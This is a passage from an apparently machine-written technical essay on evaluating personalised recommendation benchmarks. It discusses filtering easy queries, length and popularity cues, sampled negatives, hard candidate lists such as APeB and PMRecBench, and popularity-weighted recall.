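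A benchmark built from real choices gives researchers less freedom than SWAG did. They cannot rewrite the target, because it has to be what the person really bought, watched or found persuasive. If a query is too easy without the user's history, they can drop it or look for better negatives.

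## How far can a filtered benchmark be trusted?

After a no-history filter, the filter models seldom find the target without the user's history. A model with a better score is not necessarily using the history, because a score can also rise through luck or because the model guesses differently from the filter models. Some of the surviving queries are bad.

### Lucky and unlucky runs

Suppose a filter model has a true solve rate of 0.30 on every query, and a query stays if the model solves it in at most three of ten runs. The model solves the surviving queries in about 21% of the filter runs, because the filter removed the queries on which it did better. In new runs, its solve rate on the surviving queries returns to 30%, an effect called regression to the mean, because the queries the filter kept are no harder than the ones it removed.

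If researchers use the 0.21 from the filter runs as the no-history baseline, a model that ignores the history will score 0.30 when they test it with histories, and they will report a gain from history of 0.09 that doesn't exist. The error is smaller when the solve rates vary. In the previous section's mix of 100 queries with a solve rate of 0.1 and 100 with a rate of 0.5, the surviving queries average 0.12 in the filter runs and 0.16 in new ones.

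The remedy is to discard the filter runs and measure the no-history baseline again. *PRIME*, which introduced the Change My View benchmark, reports ten runs per model for the filter and ten for the results, but does not say whether the no-history results come from new runs. The omission matters only for the two models used for the filter, because the other four had no filter runs to reuse.

A related problem remains even with new runs, because a model may pick the same wrong reply every time and so have a true solve rate of zero. Adding any text to the prompt could disturb that choice. If the choice among ten candidates became random, Hit@1 would rise from 0 to 0.10 even if the added history was irrelevant. Swapping in another user's history can reveal this, since it should disturb the choice about as much.

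A filtered set also hides most of the harm that a history can do. For any set of queries,

$$\text{gain from history} = \text{share newly solved} - \text{share no longer solved}.$$

If a filter keeps only the queries that a model never solves without the history, the results can show where the history helps but not where it hurts. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 queries without histories. With histories, it solves ten of the other 40 but fails ten of the original 60. The net gain is zero over all 100 queries but 25 points over the 40 that the filter keeps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, reports losses as well as gains for this reason.

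### When another model guesses better

*PRIME* used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to filter the Change My View queries, then tested those two models and four others. Chance for Hit@1 was 10% in both the filter runs and the tests.

| Model | Used as a filter | Hit@1 without history | Hit@1 after training on the author's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | No | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 14.5% | 17.2% |
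| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 16.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Phi-4 | No | 18.0% | 19.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 19.4% | 23.4% |

All six models beat chance without any history. Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from the same family as one of the filter models, scored almost as well without history as Llama-3.1-8B did after training on it. A ranking by final score would therefore place a model with no information about the author close to one trained on years of the author's discussions. Comparing each model's final score with its own no-history score avoids this problem. Training on history added 4.0 points for Qwen2.5-14B, 3.3 for Llama-3.1-8B and almost nothing for Qwen2.5-7B.

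The difference between models can be much larger. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a filter for multiple-choice law questions, in which the models saw the answer options but not the question. The filter ran until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.204 on the remaining items. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items.

Weaker models showed little sign of this. Only four of 17 models gained more than 0.015 from the options alone. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to do well, with a score of 0.292, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and "A" was right 29% of the time. After correcting for this bias, its advantage was 0.005. Shuffling the candidates prevents the same mistake in a recommendation benchmark.

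The filter therefore has to be rerun as models improve. The models used to filter Change My View are small and date from 2024. Newer models are probably better at recognising a persuasive argument, and their training data may include the test discussions from 2023 and 2024.

Filtering can also favour one model over another. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 queries without histories, 25 of them the same. If the filter removes the queries that A solves, A scores 0 on the remaining 50 and B scores 0.50, although neither model uses histories. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this rewards models for being different without being better. Subtracting each model's own baseline correctly gives both a gain of zero, but the comparison still isn't entirely fair, because B could gain at most 0.50 and A could gain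 1.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect on four tests of language understanding. They filtered each test with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn, then ranked all 18 on every filtered version. MNLI has the same three answers as SNLI, so chance is about 33%. Most models scored 80% to 90% on it before filtering, but none scored above 45% after it was filtered with one of the strongest models.

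Models dropped several places in the ranking when they were the filter, except the weakest, which had no room to fall and did not rise either. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of this is noise, because a few answers can change a model's place when all the scores are between 35% and 45%.

The effect may be smaller for a no-history filter than for AFLite, because a model that failed on a query without the history can still solve it with the history. The five filters for HorizonBench, which simulates users whose preferences change, included two OpenAI models and two Claude models. Li and colleagues found that seven of eight OpenAI models scored below chance but none of eight Claude models did, so the choice of filter models can't be the whole explanation. The model that wrote the questions also mattered a little, as Claude models scored 4.8 points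 lower on questions written by a Claude model than on the others.

Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the filtered set is. They also suggest combining several different filter models. This would spread the disadvantage more evenly, but it would take more computation and wouldn't fix unreliable labels.

### Hard queries and personal queries

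A Change My View query may be hard because the answer depends on the author's outlook, because the subject is technical, or because two replies make the same point. The filter can't separate these kinds of difficulty. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

If the queries left after filtering depend on the author, the author's history should help. *PRIME* tried several ways of using that history. Each score below is the average of Hit@1, Hit@3 and two measures that give more credit for a higher rank. A random order would score about 20.

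| Use of the author's history | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Most recent discussions in the prompt | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| Most relevant discussions in the prompt | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Written summary of the history in the prompt | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| Training to write the author's posts from their titles | 29.8 | 28.4 |
| Training to pick the replies that changed the author's mind | 31.2 | 30.2 |

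Putting history in the prompt made little difference to Llama and made Qwen worse. This could mean that the queries don't depend on the author, or that the prompts contained too little history, since they included only three past discussions while the average author had about 183. A model may also be bad at using the history it is given. In APeB, the benchmark of products that shoppers viewed or bought, Yang and colleagues found that language models struggled to benefit from histories that substantially helped UniSAR, a conventional recommender.

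Training on the history helped both models, which suggests that the Change My View histories are useful too. But some of that gain may not be personal, because a model that learns which replies changed one author's mind may also learn what persuades people on the forum in general. Training on the posts alone can't teach this, because they contain no replies. Posts-only training added 3.2 points for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen, so the evidence for personalisation is stronger for Llama. Even the gain from posts alone might come from learning how people write on the forum. Training on a different author's history would help separate these effects.

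A filter can also concentrate mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries have the wrong target and the filter keeps 410 queries, the same share as in Change My View. If models can only guess on those 50, about 95% of them will survive and make up nearly 12% of the benchmark instead of 5%. For example, a post's author may have given no delta to an excellent reply because they never read it. If that reply is a negative, good models will keep choosing it, and the filter will keep the query because their choice is marked wrong.

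Phang and colleagues found signs of this in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each example. The stronger the filter model, the less those people agreed about the examples that remained. They agreed strongly about the examples that the filter removed first. The researchers could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

If five people prefer different films, a query about films may still be what a personalisation benchmark needs. A better check is whether people agree on the target after reading the user's history. That is a lot of work when the history is long, so the HorizonBench annotators read only the important parts.

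Another check is to tell the model the missing fact. Li and colleagues gave models only the relevant conversations for 200 questions, then added one sentence in which the user stated the changed preference. Accuracy rose from 27% to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 69% for Gemini 4 Argon, so many of the questions were answerable and did depend on that fact. Even with the added sentence, the models missed 51% and 31% of the questions respectively, and some of those questions may be faulty.

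Statistical checks can narrow the search for faulty queries. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates each model's ability from its answers and uses the estimates to flag questions that are probably mislabelled. A query that strong models miss more often than weak ones may well be faulty, or it might come from a user with unusual tastes, so someone should read it before deleting it.

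Keeping only the queries that a model solves with the history and fails without it guarantees a positive gain for that model, even if the history did nothing and the runs differed only by luck. Ryan and colleagues avoided this circularity in one of their filters by asking whether reasonable people could disagree about the answers, without looking at whether the history helped.

### Cues that survive the filter

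Length is a likely cue in the Change My View benchmark, where the winning replies are longer on average. A program that always picks the longest reply needs neither the author's history nor a language model, so researchers should report its score.

That score could be high. Suppose the lengths follow exponential distributions with the benchmark's averages (200 tokens for winning replies, 106 for the others), so that short replies are common and very long ones rare. The target would then be the longest of ten replies about 27% of the time, which is higher than every score in the first table and the 24.3% that the full PRIME system reached with Qwen2.5-14B. The real figure may be quite different, because a few very long replies can raise an average without making most targets longer than their rivals, so the calculation shows only that reply length is too large a cue to ignore.

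Length could also explain part of the gain from training. If winning replies were also longer in the author's earlier discussions, a model trained to pick them could learn to prefer long replies. Its score would then rise even though it had learned nothing specific to that author.

In EvoArena, Xu and colleagues checked that no answer option stood out by its length, level of detail or formatting. Researchers can't rewrite the real replies in Change My View, but they can choose different negatives. Each target has 47.5 negatives on average, which is often enough to pick nine of similar length. Longer replies may be more persuasive because they contain more arguments, but length would still be a general cue rather than a personal one.

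If the longest-reply rule and the no-history baseline both scored at chance, the benchmark could still contain shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed how this can happen, using altered versions of SNLI. In one version they added a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The combination A and B meant that the hypothesis followed from the premise, A and F meant a contradiction, and A and D meant neither. Other combinations worked in the same way. Each code word appeared with all three answers, so a model that saw only one sentence could not use them, but a model that saw both could get every answer right from the code words alone.

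The original SNLI had a milder version of this problem. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so one extra word solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. For example, "camera" helped the classifier recognise that "The young boy is crying" was a contradiction, because the training data contained similar pairs in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis.

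The same thing could happen in a shoe shop's benchmark if every target were in the customer's size and the negatives came in random sizes. A model could then find most targets by matching the size in the customer's history, but the sizes would be no help without that history. The history would raise the score a lot, and replacing it with another customer's would usually lower the score. The model would be using personal information without having learned anything about the customer's taste in shoes.

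To look for such cues, researchers can give the model only a small part of the history, such as the sizes, much as Feng and colleagues did with the premise. If the sizes alone produce most of the gain, the benchmark needs negatives in the right size. Each test can only detect a cue that someone has thought of, and Feng and colleagues point out that nobody can list them all.

Finding a cue doesn't prove that a model uses it either. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses testing this with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the input. *Auditing Failure Attribution* changes one cue and leaves the evidence for the right answer unchanged. On Change My View, researchers could lengthen a short wrong reply without adding any new argument. If the model then switched to that reply, its choice would depend on length.

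### What 133 queries can show

For a single run over n queries, a rough 95% confidence interval for Hit@1 is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where p is the score. With 133 queries and a score of 19.4%, the margin is 6.7 points, so the interval runs from about 13% to 26%. With all 327 original queries, the margin would be 4.3 points.

*PRIME* averages ten runs, which puts the margin somewhere between about 2 and 6.7 points, depending on the queries. It would be about 2 if a model had the same chance of solving each query, and would stay at 6.7 if the model always solved some and never solved the others. The queries also come from only 41 authors, and queries by the same author may be alike, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Li and colleagues allowed for this in HorizonBench by resampling whole users when they calculated some of their intervals.

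A gain is the difference between two scores on the same queries, so its margin of error depends on how many results change. The 4-point gain for Qwen2.5-14B is an example.

| Newly solved with history | No longer solved | Gain | Margin for a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4 points | 4.1 points |
| 15% | 11% | 4 points | 8.6 points |

Even in the better case, a single run could not clearly distinguish this gain from zero. Ten runs make it easier to detect, and all six models scored at least slightly higher after training, which is reassuring. But they all answered the same 133 queries, so this is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be.

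Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. A benchmark therefore has to be hard or very large, which is a fair argument for removing easy queries. But removing them doesn't make a gain easier to detect. If histories made no difference to the 194 deleted queries, putting them back would reduce a gain of 4 points to 1.6 and shrink the margin of error in the same proportion.

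Deleting queries may leave a benchmark with people who benefit more from personalisation than average. The authors whom the filter removed from Change My View altogether probably include some who respond to the same arguments as most people. A company deciding whether personalisation is worth its cost needs to know the gain across all its users. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) raises the same concern about deleting test items that a model may have seen in training, because the remaining items may not represent the original benchmark.

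### Keeping the easy queries

An alternative is to keep every query and report the results by difficulty. Here is an invented example with 400 queries.

| Solve rate without history | Queries | Hit@1 without history | Hit@1 with history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.3 | 200 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Above 0.7 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
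| All queries | 400 | 0.425 | 0.46 | 0.035 |

A filter would keep only the first row, which shows a gain of 0.10. In the full table, histories improve results on the hard queries but worsen them on the easy ones, presumably because an old interest overrides an obvious answer. The gain over all queries is about a third of the filtered figure.

The runs used to sort the queries must be separate from the runs used to score them. Otherwise the hardest group will seem to improve and the easiest group will seem to get worse, even if the histories have no effect. Sorting with models that are not in the test is better still, because the tested models' failures then don't decide which queries count as hard.

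When a benchmark's easy queries have been deleted, researchers can at least check whether a finding depends on the filter's threshold. In HorizonBench, a looser filter raised the scores considerably, but Li and colleagues' main comparison hardly changed. With the strict filter, models were 2.7 points less accurate when a user's preference had changed than when it had stayed the same. With the looser filter, the gap was 2.5 points.

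## Do harder candidate lists make the user's history matter?

Some queries are solvable without the user's history only because their negatives are too easy to rule out. If a request for moisturiser comes with a kettle and a bicycle pump as the alternatives, researchers can replace those two items instead of dropping the query.

Many benchmarks draw negatives at random from a large catalogue, so most of the negatives are obscure or unrelated to the request. Suppose a shop has 10,000 products, and 100 equally popular bestsellers account for half of all purchases. A random draw of 100 negatives contains one bestseller on average. When the customer bought a bestseller, a popularity baseline therefore ranks it first about 63% of the time. This gives a Hit@1 of about 0.32 over all purchases, compared with 0.01 by chance. Against the whole catalogue, where all 100 bestsellers tie for first place,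 the same baseline scores only 0.005.

### What a place among 100 negatives means

Suppose a model ranks the target 100th among 10,000 items. Only 99 of the other 9,999 items rank above it, so a randomly drawn negative has a 99% chance of ranking below it. The chance that all 100 negatives do so is about 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or 37%. In general, for a target at rank r among n items and m random negatives,

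$$P(\text{target comes first}) = \left(1 - \frac{r-1}{n-1}\right)^{m}.$$

The table gives this chance for several ranks, along with the chance that the target lands in the first ten.

| Rank among 10,000 items | First against 100 negatives | In the first ten against 100 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 45% |

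A product ranked 500th nearly always counts as a hit in the sampled test, even though a customer who sees ten recommendations would never see it.

In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, a short version of their 2020 paper, Krichene and Rendle show that sampling can also reverse the order of models. Their example has three recommenders, five test cases and 10,000 items. They scored each recommender once against the whole catalogue and 1,000 times against 99 random negatives. They used NDCG without a cut-off, so every rank earns some credit.

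| Recommender | Ranks of the five targets | Hit@10, all items | Hit@10, sampled | NDCG, all items | NDCG, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.150 | 0.724 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.122 | 0.444 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.208 | 0.460 |

Only C would show a user the right item in a list of ten, but A has much higher sampled scores. These scores are already averages over 1,000 draws, so more repetitions would not help. The top recommender can also change with the number of negatives. Average precision, which with one target is 1 divided by its rank, is highest for A with 200 negatives and for C with 500. Krichene and Rendle found the same problem with real recommenders on MovieLens, where the worst one ranked first on the sampled scores. AUC keeps the order in expectation, but it rises as much when a target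 moves from 101st to 100th as when it moves from second to first.

This matters for personalisation because general cues, such as popularity and product type, can often lift a target into the top 1% of a catalogue. Recommender A could simply rank well-known products of the right kind above everything else. A person's taste should help most in choosing among the hundred products that remain, but moving a target from 100th to first adds almost nothing to the sampled Hit@10.

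Researchers can partly correct for sampling by estimating the full rank from the sampled one:

$$\text{estimated rank} = 1 + \frac{(n-1)(\text{sampled rank}-1)}{m}.$$

The formula converts third place against 99 negatives from 10,000 items to an estimated rank of 203. In Krichene and Rendle's experiments, corrected scores identified the better of two models more often than uncorrected scores, but varied more from one draw to the next. The formula always converts first place to an estimated rank of 1, although coming first in a sample of 100 from 10,000 items shows only that the target is roughly in the top 100. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this a "blind spot". For users whose target comes first, they propose doubling the sample repeatedly until the target no longer does or the sample reaches a set limit. Krichene and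 Rendle advise avoiding sampling wherever possible.

### Drawing negatives by popularity

One way to stop bestsellers from standing out is to draw negatives in proportion to their popularity. In the invented shop, about half of the negatives would then be bestsellers, and the popularity baseline's Hit@1 would fall from 0.32 to about 0.01, the same as random guessing.

Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, checked whether this also puts models in the right order. They trained four neural recommenders, including SASRec and the similar BERT4Rec, on five datasets. They ranked the models by Hit@10 against all items, then against 100 negatives drawn uniformly, and then against 100 drawn by popularity. The table gives Kendall's tau between each sampled ranking and the full one. Four models form six pairs,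 so a tau of 0.67 means that one pair is in the wrong order, and −0.67 means that five are.

| Dataset | Uniform negatives | Negatives drawn by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Amazon games | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Steam | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Neither sampling method reproduced the full ranking on any dataset. With negatives drawn by popularity, BERT4Rec came first on all five datasets, but against all items it came first on two and last on two others. The distortion from uniform negatives was clearest on MovieLens-20M. SASRec had the highest sampled Hit@10 of the four models there, at 0.974, just ahead of BERT4Rec's 0.964. Against all 26,729 films, SASRec scored 0.137 and BERT4Rec 0.241.

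Adding more negatives does not clearly solve the problem. On the beauty data, the order of the models was still changing when the sample contained almost half of the 54,542 products. But *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods on 23 categories of Amazon products and found that larger samples helped on average. When methods were ranked by recall over the first ten items, the average rank correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.70 with ten uniform negatives to 0.80 with 100, and from 0.54 to 0.62 when negatives were drawn by popularity.

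These results show that popularity sampling is a poor substitute for ranking the whole catalogue, but not that it is a worse test of personalisation. Ranking the whole catalogue rewards models for recommending popular items, and popularity sampling removes that reward, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much each model gains from users' histories, which none of these rankings does.

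### Why researchers still sample

Sampled tests are still in use. *REPREC* (Kavuru, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) connects a conventional recommender to a language model and reports Hit@5 and Hit@10 against sampled negatives on five sets of Amazon reviews. The language model answers a yes-or-no question about each candidate, so longer lists require more computation.

On the beauty data (22,363 users and 12,101 products), testing took 348 minutes on one high-end chip. If each user had 100 negatives, as is common, ranking every product would take about 120 times as long, or 29 days. Sampling saves that time but makes the score hard to interpret. REPREC's best Hit@10 on these data was 0.450, and with 100 negatives, a model that ranked every target about 1,200th among all products would be expected to score the same. REPREC very likely does much better than that for some users and worse for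 others, but we can't tell from Hit@10 alone.

If a language model can rank only a short list, researchers can at least choose the negatives with more care.

### Products the shopper looked at

APeB does this with products that each shopper viewed but did not buy. Its 5,648 sessions come from a platform where people watch short videos and livestreams and can also buy products. Yang and colleagues kept sessions with at least two searches and at least ten views of products, videos or livestreams before the purchase. Each session has about 14 candidates, so random guessing would give a Hit@1 of roughly 7%. The history covers up to 60 days and averages 187 interactions, including 18 purchases.

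This design partly addresses the exposure problem, because the shopper has at least come across every candidate. It also makes the request less useful for telling candidates apart, because two shirts from the same search usually both match it, while a random draw from all the benchmark's products would include shampoo and snacks.

Yang and colleagues tested two versions of the request. The vague version is the first search that fits the eventual purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The refined version is the last search before the purchase that names a product type or its features, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table gives Hit@1 on the vague version. UniSAR learned from earlier searches and purchases, and the other systems are language models.

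| Model | Random candidates | Hard candidates |
|---|---|---|
| UniSAR | 81.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.3% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.1% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.9% | 25.6% |

With random candidates, GPT-5.2 appears almost perfect at predicting what shoppers will choose and leads UniSAR by nearly 15 points, but the lead disappears with hard candidates. The models probably differed on the random lists mostly in how well they matched products to a loosely worded request. The newer GPT-5.5 didn't close the gap, scoring 25.4% on the hard lists.

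The choice of score affects the comparison too. GPT-5.2 placed the purchased product among its first five in 78.3% of sessions, compared with 59.2% for UniSAR, but it was no better at ranking that product first.

Harder candidates did not make GPT-5.2 rely on the history. Without the history it still scored 23.8%, more than three times chance, whereas UniSAR fell to 14.1%. The refined request made a bigger difference, raising GPT-5.2's score with the history to 37.4%. UniSAR's result suggests that the history can help on the hard lists, but a low score on them doesn't show that a model used the history but personalised poorly.

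Some of the remaining cues may come from the candidate list itself. The products a shopper viewed reflect what they were looking for, so the most typical candidate could be a good guess. If someone viewed ten black jackets and three red ones, a model could pick a black jacket without using the shopper's history. Adding jackets the shopper never viewed would weaken this cue, but it would also bring back negatives the shopper may never have seen.

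Hard lists are also samples in Krichene and Rendle's sense. They test how well a model makes the final choice among products a shopper has already found, and a model that does this well may be bad at finding those products among millions.

### Separating the request from the taste

PMRecBench uses two groups of negatives to distinguish misunderstanding the request from misunderstanding the user, which a single score on a hard list can't do. It has 510 queries, 258 for clothing and 252 for films. Zhang and colleagues based each request on a pattern in the user's earlier ratings, such as high ratings for several striped shirts. The pictures in the request show items the user had rated.

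The harder version of the benchmark replaces ten of the 29 random negatives with two groups of five:

- items that the user later rated highly but that violate the request, such as plain shirts this person loves
- items that satisfy the request but that the user disliked or never interacted with, such as other striped shirts.

The target satisfies the request and received a high rating. A model that relies only on taste will struggle to separate it from the first group, and a model that relies only on the request will struggle with the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore count how often the target outranks the members of each group:

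$$U = \frac{\text{pairs in which the target beats a request-violating item}}{\text{all such pairs}},$$

$$P = \frac{\text{pairs in which the target beats a request-satisfying item}}{\text{all such pairs}}.$$

U stands for requirement understanding and P for preference following. If the target ranks below one of the plain shirts and two of the striped ones, U is 0.8 and P is 0.6 for that query. A random order gives 0.5 for both on average.

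The main tests used four agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools. The tools looked up the user's ratings, item details and collaborative filtering scores. Running on the open model Gemma-4-31B, the agents scored 0.85 to 0.95 on U and 0.71 to 0.84 on P. Their NDCG@1 was 0.20 to 0.26 lower than with random negatives. On clothing, for example, the ReAct agent's NDCG@1 fell from 0.578 to 0.332.

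Two much simpler methods help interpret these numbers. One ranks candidates by collaborative filtering, without using the request. The other ranks them by how closely their pictures resemble those in the request and does not use the user's history.

| Method | Clothing: U | Clothing: P | Films: U | Films: P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering only | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Picture similarity only | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
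| Average of the four agents | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On films, collaborative filtering alone followed preferences better than the agents did, even though the agents could look up its scores. But picture similarity reached 0.64 and 0.69 on P without using any history. One likely reason is that the pictures show items from the user's past, so the request reveals some of the user's taste. A baseline of 0.5 on P is therefore too low for judging whether a model uses the history.

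Zhang and colleagues also gave the agents the history and collaborative filtering scores without the request, then added the request. Average P fell from 0.785 to 0.739 on clothing and from 0.868 to 0.826 on films. This is surprising because the target and all its competitors in this comparison satisfy the request, so reading it shouldn't favour the competitors. The 95% confidence intervals for the falls, 0.005 to 0.088 on clothing and 0.006 to 0.078 on films, only just exclude zero. But P also fell for every agent on a second language model, Qwen3.6-35B, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

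The request still improved the overall ranking because it helped the agents reject items that violated it. A benchmark that reported only NDCG would show this improvement but not the loss in preference following.

The pictures seem to be part of the cause. When a plain statement of the required features replaced the pictures, P no longer fell significantly. When the language model wrote its own description of the request from the pictures, P fell further than it had with the pictures. The agents may be reading too much into the pictures. In one case, the request concerned only the plain pattern of a black satin robe in a picture. The agent ranked two black satin items for women first, although the customer had mostly bought men's clothes. Its written reasoning mentioned this conflict, but the ranking stayed the same.

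The researchers examined 125 failures across five language models. They traced 58% to the model reading the request correctly but then ranking on the request alone, and 21% to misreading the request. Changing the language model did not solve the problem. With ReAct as the agent, the commercial models GPT-6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.68 to 0.72 on P for clothing, below Gemma's 0.76. At least two of their makers also sell larger models, which might do better.

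### When the wrong answer is not wrong

In most cases, P compares an item the user liked with competitors the user may or may not have liked, although the name "preference following" suggests that the user disliked them. Few users had given low ratings to five items that also fitted the request, so Zhang and colleagues filled the gaps with items the user had never interacted with. To try to avoid accidental good matches, they limited how many features a filler could share with items the user had rated three stars or more, but the user might still have loved some of the fillers.

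The fillers could also make P too easy. An item that someone has rated is likely to be more popular than one they have never come across, so a model could get many of these comparisons right by picking the more popular item. A popularity baseline on the same pairs would show how large this effect is.

Only 14.7% of the queries allow comparisons with items that users disliked. On those, the Gemma agents' P with both history and request was 0.517 for clothing, barely better than guessing, and 0.670 for films, compared with 0.739 and 0.826 against all the competitors. People had chosen to buy or watch the items they disliked, so these are probably closer to their tastes than the fillers and harder to rule out. The exact figures are uncertain because there are only about 75 such queries across both domains, but the full P score clearly doesn't measure how often agents tell likes from dislikes.

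APeB has a related problem, because a shopper may like several products and need only one. Suppose someone would be equally happy with three of the 14 jackets they viewed and buys one of the three more or less at random. A model that captured their taste perfectly would have an expected Hit@1 of 33%. It would be marked wrong whenever it ranked one of the other two first, even if the shopper came back and bought that jacket the following week.

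Human judges' results give some idea of what is achievable. On 100 of the APeB sessions, the judges ranked the purchased product first 34% of the time with the vague request, and GPT-5.2 did so 25% of the time. With the refined request, the figures were 40% and 38%. A model could score higher than 34% on the vague request, because human judges can miss patterns in a long history, but 34% is still a more useful comparison for GPT-5.2's score than 100%. With only 100 sessions, the nine-point gap could be partly luck.

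Price, a discount or fast delivery may also decide a purchase. Yang and colleagues tested this in 500 sessions by asking GPT-5.2 to identify the purchased item when paired with one viewed alternative at a time. Given only price, promotion and delivery details, it was correct 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It was correct 83.1% of the time with all the product information, and 81.8% when only the price, promotion and delivery details were removed. The recorded commercial details therefore seem to explain only a small part of the choices.

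Other influences are harder to see in the data. The platform may have shown one product at the top of the page, or the jacket the shopper preferred may have sold out in their size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases depend on what the platform displays and has in stock. They report that fewer than 1% of candidates were invalid, unavailable or incomplete, but a check at the product level could miss a size that had sold out. A shop that records stock by size could remove candidates unavailable in the shopper's size before the test, and one that sometimes shuffles its search results could check how often shoppers buy a product because it is listed first.

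## Can the scoring cancel out popularity and item quality?

Filters and harder candidate lists change what a recommender has to rank. Researchers can also keep the queries the same and change how much each hit counts, so that finding a bestseller adds less to the score than finding an obscure item.

### Equal credit for every item

Steck (2011), in *Item popularity and recommendation accuracy*, proposed an accuracy measure that researchers can tune gradually towards less popular items. In this measure, called popularity-stratified recall, the weight of each target depends on its popularity p(i):

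$$\text{recall}_\beta = \frac{\sum_{\text{targets found}} p(i)^{-\beta}}{\sum_{\text{all targets}} p(i)^{-\beta}}.$$

The exponent β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0, the score is ordinary recall. With β at 1 and popularity counted in the test data, every item has the same total weight, however many people chose it.

In the nine-item shop from the first section, item A has 60 of the 100 test purchases and each of the eight niche items has five. With β at 1, a purchase of A counts for 1/60 and a niche purchase for 1/5. The score is then the average, over the nine items, of the share of each item's purchases that the recommender found. A recommender that always shows A finds all of A's purchases and none of the others, so it scores 1/9.

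| Recommender | β = 0 (ordinary Hit@1) | β = 0.3 | β = 1 (equal weight per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show A | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Model X | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Model Y | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Model Y moves from last place to first, overtaking model X when β passes about 0.37.

With equal weights, every recommender that ignores the customer's history also has an expected score at chance. Such a recommender shows each item with some fixed probability, so on average it correctly predicts that share of the item's purchases. The nine probabilities add up to 1, so their average, which is the expected score, is 1/9 whether the recommender always shows A, always shows the same niche item or picks at random. A score of 0.71 therefore has to come from information about the customers.

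The correction only works if the weights match the test data. Suppose p(i) comes from older sales figures, and one niche item has since tripled its sales to 15. A program that always shows that item then scores 0.27. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of a typed request, because matching the request raises the score at any β.

A simpler option is to report the score separately for popular and unpopular targets. *Evaluating Performance and Bias of Negative Sampling in Large-Scale Sequential Recommendation Models* (Prakash, Bermperidis and Chennu, 2024) does this for SASRec trained with different kinds of negatives. On MovieLens-10M, the head is the most popular 2% of films and the tail is the least popular 91%. The table gives Hit@10 in per cent.

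| Recommender | All targets | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity baseline | 0.64 | 5.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SASRec, random negatives | 1.04 | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| SASRec, other users' items as negatives | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The first and last rows have similar totals but almost no hits in common. The last version learned from negatives that were often popular films, which seems to have taught it to avoid popular films. A reader who saw only the totals would conclude that it was slightly worse than the popularity baseline and might not notice that it could find obscure films.

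### Weighting by exposure

Equal weight per item removes differences in appeal as well as differences in exposure. Inverse-propensity weighting is an attempt to remove only the second. An item's propensity, P(i), is the chance that a user who would like it has left a record of it. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, adapted the method to data such as clicks and purchases. For one user,

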